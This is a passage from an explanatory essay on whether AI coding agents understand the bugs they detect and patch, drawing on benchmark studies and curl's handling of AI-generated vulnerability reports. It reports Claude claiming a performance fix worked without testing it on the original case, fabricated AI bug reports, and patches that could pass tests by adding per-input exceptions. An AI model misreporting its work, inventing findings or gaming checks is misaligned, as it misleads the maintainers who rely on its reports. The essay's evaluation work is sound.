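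*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent writes a patch, and a second agent then looks for another input that triggers the same vulnerability. In 41% of runs, the second agent found such an input after the patch had already stopped the original one. The first agent then had to improve the patch, and every new input became a permanent requirement.

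The researchers scored the final patches on inputs that neither agent had seen. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7% of the inputs that the developers' official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code working in a single pass. On another set of inputs, which the official fixes had failed to block, P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5% and Claude Code's blocked 42.1%. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix.

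Blocking more inputs doesn't necessarily mean the agent understood more. An agent could add a separate exception for every input it is shown, and the second agent, with its limited search budget, might not find an input that the exceptions miss. Testing the patch on inputs kept hidden until the end reduces this problem. Evaluators also need to check that legitimate inputs still work, since a patch that disables the whole feature blocks every input.

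Evaluators can also derive the test from the agent's explanation. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns explanations of bugs into executable tests and runs them on patches. These tests rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches. Of the 140 they missed, 53 passed because the test checked only that an error message no longer appeared, so it too tested only the symptom. B's explanation would lead to a similarly weak test because B doesn't know that `ship()` matters.

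Salesforce's benchmark VIBEPASS requires a model to judge whether a nearly correct program is faulty, write a test that exposes the fault, and use that diagnosis to repair the program. None of the 12 models Salesforce tested could do this reliably across 173 programs.

### The same mistake elsewhere

An agent that understands a defect should also recognise it in places where nobody has reported a failure. The AI Cyber Challenge tested this by accident. The network program shadowsocks had five vulnerabilities in one large function, all with the same faulty pattern. Three of the competing systems noticed the pattern and corrected every instance, including some they had never managed to trigger.

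This is better evidence than a single repair, though the five instances were close together and looked alike, so matching text might have been enough. An evaluator can make the test harder by including correct code that looks like the defect. In the shop example, the agent should change the test of `paid_at` in `ship()` and leave alone the line that prints the payment date on the receipt. An agent that changes both has learned that `paid_at` is suspicious but not why. The agents in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, which edited programs whose bugs were already fixed, might well fail this harder test.

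Related defects can also look nothing alike. Suppose the shop had a function that reopened cancelled orders by setting `state` to PAID, without checking whether the customer had already received a refund. The function wouldn't contain `paid_at`, but it would bring the double refund back even after C's repair. To find it, an agent would have to work out which actions can take an order out of REFUNDED.

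### Predicting what the patch will change

Before the agent edits anything, an evaluator can ask it which behaviours its planned patch will change and which it will preserve. Zeller asks much the same of human developers.

The choice of questions matters here too. If we ask B which of the twelve cells its patch will change, it correctly answers that `refund()` will start refusing orders in REFUNDED and that nothing else will change. But it still mispredicts what the patched shop does after pay, refund, ship, refund. The evaluator therefore has to ask about sequences that pass through code the patch doesn't touch.

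C would predict that its repair will change three cells. One is `ship()` for an order in SHIPPED, which will no longer send a second parcel. If the warehouse has been using the second parcel to replace lost ones, the shop can use C's prediction to decide what to do before anyone changes the code.

The agents trained by Ge and colleagues predict only whether the next check will pass. Asking an agent to predict behaviour outside the tests would reveal more. In the PHP case, an agent planning to reject unexpected types could correctly predict that the crash would stop and every existing test would pass. If it were asked what would happen to `range(9.9, '0')`, it would have to answer either that PHP will now refuse the call, which would expose the flaw in its plan, or that the call will still work, which anyone could disprove by running it.

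## Why does a coarse or wrong model matter if the bug is found anyway?

A developer who receives an input that crashes a program may not care whether the agent that found it could answer such questions, because the input crashes the program even if the agent misunderstands the bug.

### The case for detection alone

Running the program can confirm a bug report even if its explanation is wrong. Agent A attributes the double refund to simultaneous requests, but a developer who calls pay once and then refund twice will see the money returned twice, and can look for the cause without A. Fuzzers have found bugs for years by crashing programs, with no theory of how those programs work.

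Reports have also become easier to confirm. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-generated reports to curl are typically accurate and often include a good reproducer, which triggers the problem on demand. Building one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, and "now it's just a prompt or two".

People also fix bugs with an incomplete understanding of the code, since hardly anyone knows all of a large program. Stenberg complains that AIs are bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and at judging how serious it is, but he adds that human reporters have the same trouble.

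Six months of scanning with Anthropic's latest models produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A candidate is any crash or hypothesis that has not yet been reviewed (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that developers had patched. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), curl's October release alone was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, and all of the hundreds of reports the project had received in the preceding months involved AI.

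For a claim that a particular input makes a program fail, this case is convincing. But agents make other kinds of claim as well.

### One run against all runs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that one run that triggers an error proves the error is possible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every run that could trigger it.

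Suppose the shop installs B's patch to `refund()`. A tester could repeat the steps in the original complaint and then make ten thousand ordinary purchases without seeing a double refund, but the sequence pay, refund, ship, refund would still produce one. The claim that the patched shop is safe therefore rests on B's understanding of the program, which is wrong about `ship()`.

The same is true when an agent dismisses a warning or reports that no related defects exist. A crash proves that something is wrong, but to rate its severity, an evaluator still has to work out who could cause it and what they would gain.

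A short list of bugs is weak evidence that few remain. In May 2026, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's model Mythos had found one vulnerability in curl. The next month's release had a record 18, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a rival tool and found six of them. This doesn't show that Mythos misunderstood curl, because it may never have examined the relevant code.

### When is a coarse model good enough?

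A coarse model treats several different states of the real program as one. It is good enough for a question if the states it merges all have the same answer to that question. This is a weaker requirement than the equivalence L* tests for, where merged states must match on every later response.

A model of the order program with only two states, "never paid" and "paid at some time", is enough to prove that no order ships before it has been paid for, however many calls anyone makes. `ship()` rejects every order in the "never paid" state, and only `pay()` moves an order out of that state.

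The same model can't express the rule "at most one refund", because "paid at some time" includes orders with no refund, one refund and several. Using the program's four labels wouldn't help. SHIPPED includes orders that nobody has refunded and orders that `ship()` moved there after a refund. Four different states do answer the question:

| State | `pay()` | `ship()` | `refund()` |
|---|---|---|---|
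| Never paid | go to "paid, no refund" | refuse | refuse |
| Paid, no refund | refuse | no change | go to "one refund" |
| One refund | refuse | no change | **go to "several refunds"** |
| Several refunds | refuse | no change | no change |

So one four-state model can be too coarse while another is adequate, depending on which situations share a state.

B's patch changes where the lines have to be drawn. In the patched shop, some orders with one refund are in REFUNDED, where `refund()` rejects them, and others are back in SHIPPED, where `refund()` pays again. The table merges these two groups, so it can no longer be used to answer the question.

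A model that merges such states may raise a false alarm about some orders if it marks a second refund as possible for all of them. It hides the bug if it marks them all as refused. Li and colleagues rely on the first kind of error not hiding real bugs. When their analysis skips a check that the real program performs, it includes some inputs that the check would reject, which may leave a false alarm in place.

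### Real bugs that agents dismissed

Static scanners search code for suspicious patterns without running it, and they produce so many false alarms that companies have started using language models to filter them. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on this task. Its main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, has 2,740 small Java programs, about half with a planted vulnerability.

At least one scanner flagged 98.3% of the sound programs. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%. When Xiong and Zhang gave the same agent the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 (22%) as false alarms. The rate depended heavily on vulnerability type.

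| Type | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the first three types, an attacker's text ends up somewhere dangerous, and the agent can follow it through the code. A weak hash function gives the agent no such text to follow, so it has to know that the function is outdated and that this matters here.

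The experiment shows that the agent dismissed these vulnerabilities, but not that it misread the programs. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it may have treated some warnings as mere advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. Only assuming nonexistent protections would mean it had a wrong model of the program. An agent that recognises an outdated hash function and considers it harmless is using a different definition of a vulnerability from the benchmark's.

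The rate also varied widely on real projects. In 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, the same agent dismissed one of 28 real problems. In 50 alerts from Java projects, the OpenHands agent with GPT-5 dismissed about two thirds of the real problems. Both samples are small, and the models are from 2025.

Li and colleagues offer clearer evidence of misunderstanding. They used 200 scanner warnings about Android drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 with access to the full source code, dismissed 18 of the 40 warnings that were confirmed bugs. When the researchers told it to prioritize avoiding dismissing real bugs, it still dismissed 11.

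One bug in a sound driver shows how this can happen. The driver copies numbers from a user's request into a list with 16 places. It first checks that the requested count is no greater than 16, but the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and any negative count passes. One such count is −(2³² − 17). After the check, the driver stores the count in a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the last 32 bits, and these represent 17. The driver then copies 17 numbers and writes past the end of the list.

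Anyone who thinks of the count as "at most 16" has grouped negative values with ordinary ones, though the two differ on the question being asked. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on language models both dismissed this warning. The reviewers' dismissal supports the point that people work from an incomplete picture, but it gives no reason to trust either verdict.

### Severity ratings and maintainers' time

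An agent can also find a real bug but misjudge its severity. By May, independent security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of the findings to be real bugs, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

Maintainers seem to give findings lower severity ratings than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two sets of ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

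The gap may be smaller among findings in general. Anthropic prioritizes findings with high ratings, so overestimates are more likely to reach the ledger than underestimates. Garrity, whose employer sells data for ranking vulnerabilities, thinks a prompt written by an expert on severity might produce much better ratings. If so, some of these errors come more from missing instructions than from misread code.

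Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of fabricated AI-written reports. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include one from the earlier period in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented.

Since spring, such inventions have almost disappeared, and the problem is now the number of accurate reports. In late October, the curl project was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. Assessing one takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick once the problem is confirmed. To get help from outsiders, the project decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public from 26 October, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

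Curl also joined a service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), that sends projects the company's scan results without human review. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, 44 rated low and one medium. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
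| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is very good detection. But classification was poor, because 40 of the 45 were wrongly called vulnerabilities. Some of those 40 would have counted earlier, since curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

Stenberg concludes that AI is "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context. The verdicts support this, but security context includes a project's own policy on what counts as a security issue, and an agent could get that policy wrong while describing every line of code correctly.

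In the completely wrong report, by contrast, the agent misunderstood the code. It mistook the safe way of doing something for the unsafe one, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who trusted the report would have been worse off than without it.

The time maintainers spend assessing reports is not itself evidence that an agent understands bugs poorly. Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess, so a flawless bug finder would also overload curl.

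### A fix that nobody tested on the original problem

An agent can claim that a fix works without testing the claim, even when the test would be easy. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes a session in which Claude built a data system. The program made some of its network calls one at a time and took 242 seconds to process an 18-chunk document. Claude changed the program to make several calls at once, tried it on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked. It never timed the new version on the 18-chunk document that had prompted the fix.

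Madduru's case shows that a check was missing, though the fix may have worked and Claude may have understood the delay. Making calls in parallel is a sensible remedy, but Claude's claim depended on small and large documents behaving alike. They might not if, for example, the service receiving the calls limited simultaneous calls. This was one session with one agent, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

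### Letting program analysis decide

Li and colleagues' remedy, a system called EVIDENT, uses a program called Eva instead of the language model to decide which warnings to dismiss. Eva analyses C code without running it. For each variable, it calculates a set of values that is certain to include every value the variable can have. If the error would require a value outside these sets, no run can trigger it.

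Eva is too slow to analyse a whole operating system this precisely, and a driver function on its own lacks the objects it needs. So the language model writes a small C program that creates those objects and calls the driver.

The model could build its own mistake into this program. For the sound driver, it might limit the count to values from 0 to 16, because normal users stay in that range. Eva would then correctly find no error in a program where the bug can't occur. EVIDENT guards against this with three checks:

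1. Every relevant numeric input must be able to take any value its type allows, and the model's code must not narrow it before calling the driver.
2. Eva must reach the operation that the scanner warned about.
3. The analysis must not skip an earlier point on the scanner's reported path and still reach a later one.

If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only when all three checks pass and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise, it keeps the warning for a person to review.

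Li and colleagues compared this with other arrangements on the 200 driver warnings, using GPT-5.5 throughout.

| Arrangement | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex decides | 124 | 18 |
| Codex decides, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier filter, decides | 127 | 14 |
| Eva decides, model chooses input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
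| Eva decides, inputs unrestricted, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Model decides after seeing Eva's results | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

The second-to-last row is the best evidence here that a wrong model of a program leads an agent to miss bugs. GPT-5.5 was given Eva's results and still dismissed four real bugs. In three of those cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

EVIDENT's overall accuracy is 71.0%, lower than the 73.0% to 76.5% of the first three arrangements. But accuracy is a poor measure for this job because it treats a false alarm, which someone has to read, as no better or worse than a wrongly dismissed bug, which nobody will look at again.

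With three other language models, EVIDENT dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again no real bugs. Dismissing none of 40 real bugs is still compatible with a true dismissal rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from one scanner and two groups of drivers. The checks catch common mistakes in the model's code but don't prove that it preserves every run that matters. With GPT-5.5, people still had 58 false alarms to read.

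Eva also needs a definition of what counts as an error. Writing past the end of an array is always an error in C, but the language has no rule against a second refund, so somebody has to state that rule before Eva can check it.

### Writing down the rule

In *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, the computer scientist Ben Livshits argues that defenders should use agents to discover such unwritten rules rather than hunt for bugs one at a time. Fixing a reported bug removes one instance but leaves the rule undocumented. Adding the rule to the code as an invariant also checks for the same failure in later versions and by other routes.

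Livshits's main example is CODE-AUGUR, a system by Luo and colleagues. When its agent judges a piece of code safe, it must add the assumptions behind that judgment to the code as assertions (checks that report an error when a condition is false). A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make an assertion fail. A failure means that either the code or the agent's assumption is wrong.

One bug is in Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. The library checks that an image's declared format fits its colour profile, and an agent reading this check may well judge the code safe. But if the profile has a wildcard, the check succeeds without comparing the number of colour channels. A malicious file can then declare 13 channels where the profile has one, and a later function reads past the end of the pixel. Ordinary fuzzing gets no signal from the mismatch itself, because it doesn't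 crash the program. An assertion that the two numbers are equal makes the program fail as soon as the mismatch occurs.

Agent B would benefit from the same discipline. B thinks `ship()` refuses refunded orders, so it would have to assert that no order is in REFUNDED when a parcel leaves. The sequence pay, refund, ship violates that assertion, so the fuzzer would expose both B's mistake and the defect in `ship()`, which B had never suspected.

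Invariants can also show that a repair is incomplete. In GPSD, a program that reads satellite receivers, developers fixed an overflow by limiting one loop. CODE-AUGUR had inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of the list that holds them. This invariant showed that about ten other drivers still copied unchecked numbers into the program. In a smaller case that Madduru saw, Claude fixed an inconsistency between two functions, and the same mistake appeared in a second place before anyone tested the underlying rule directly.

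According to Livshits, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent systems on two benchmarks. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed. These results don't separate the benefit of writing down assumptions from the benefit of a better-directed fuzzer.

Livshits also says that the inferred invariants are mostly shallow, such as bounds on a number, and that a model that misunderstands a component will write its misunderstanding into the code. The agent that took Focalboard's empty sidebar for intended behaviour would presumably have written an invariant to protect it. And if a fuzzer fails to violate an assertion, that doesn't confirm that the assertion always holds. Still, a shop owner can read "at most one refund per order" and say whether it is right, which is much easier than checking an agent's whole account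 of the program.

### Which uses need comprehension?

The answer depends on what someone intends to do with the agent's claim and whether anything else can check it.

| Claim | Independent check | What still depends on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| This input makes the program fail | run it | whether the result is a failure, if nothing crashes |
| This warning is a false alarm | analysis that covers every run | the whole verdict, if no such analysis is available |
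| This bug is severe | a working attack, in part | who could carry out the attack and what harm it would do |
| This patch removes the cause | the original failure, unseen tests and invariants | behaviour that none of these cover |
| No related defects remain | an invariant and a search for violations | whether the invariant states the right rule |

The shop could reasonably use Agent A to find the double refund, because three calls confirm it. If A responds by making requests wait in a queue, someone should repeat those three calls before the shop lets A close the complaint. Agent B's patch passes that check, so B needs a harder one.

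When findings have to be checked, detecting bugs costs at least as much as the checking. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security for an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, not including any fixes.
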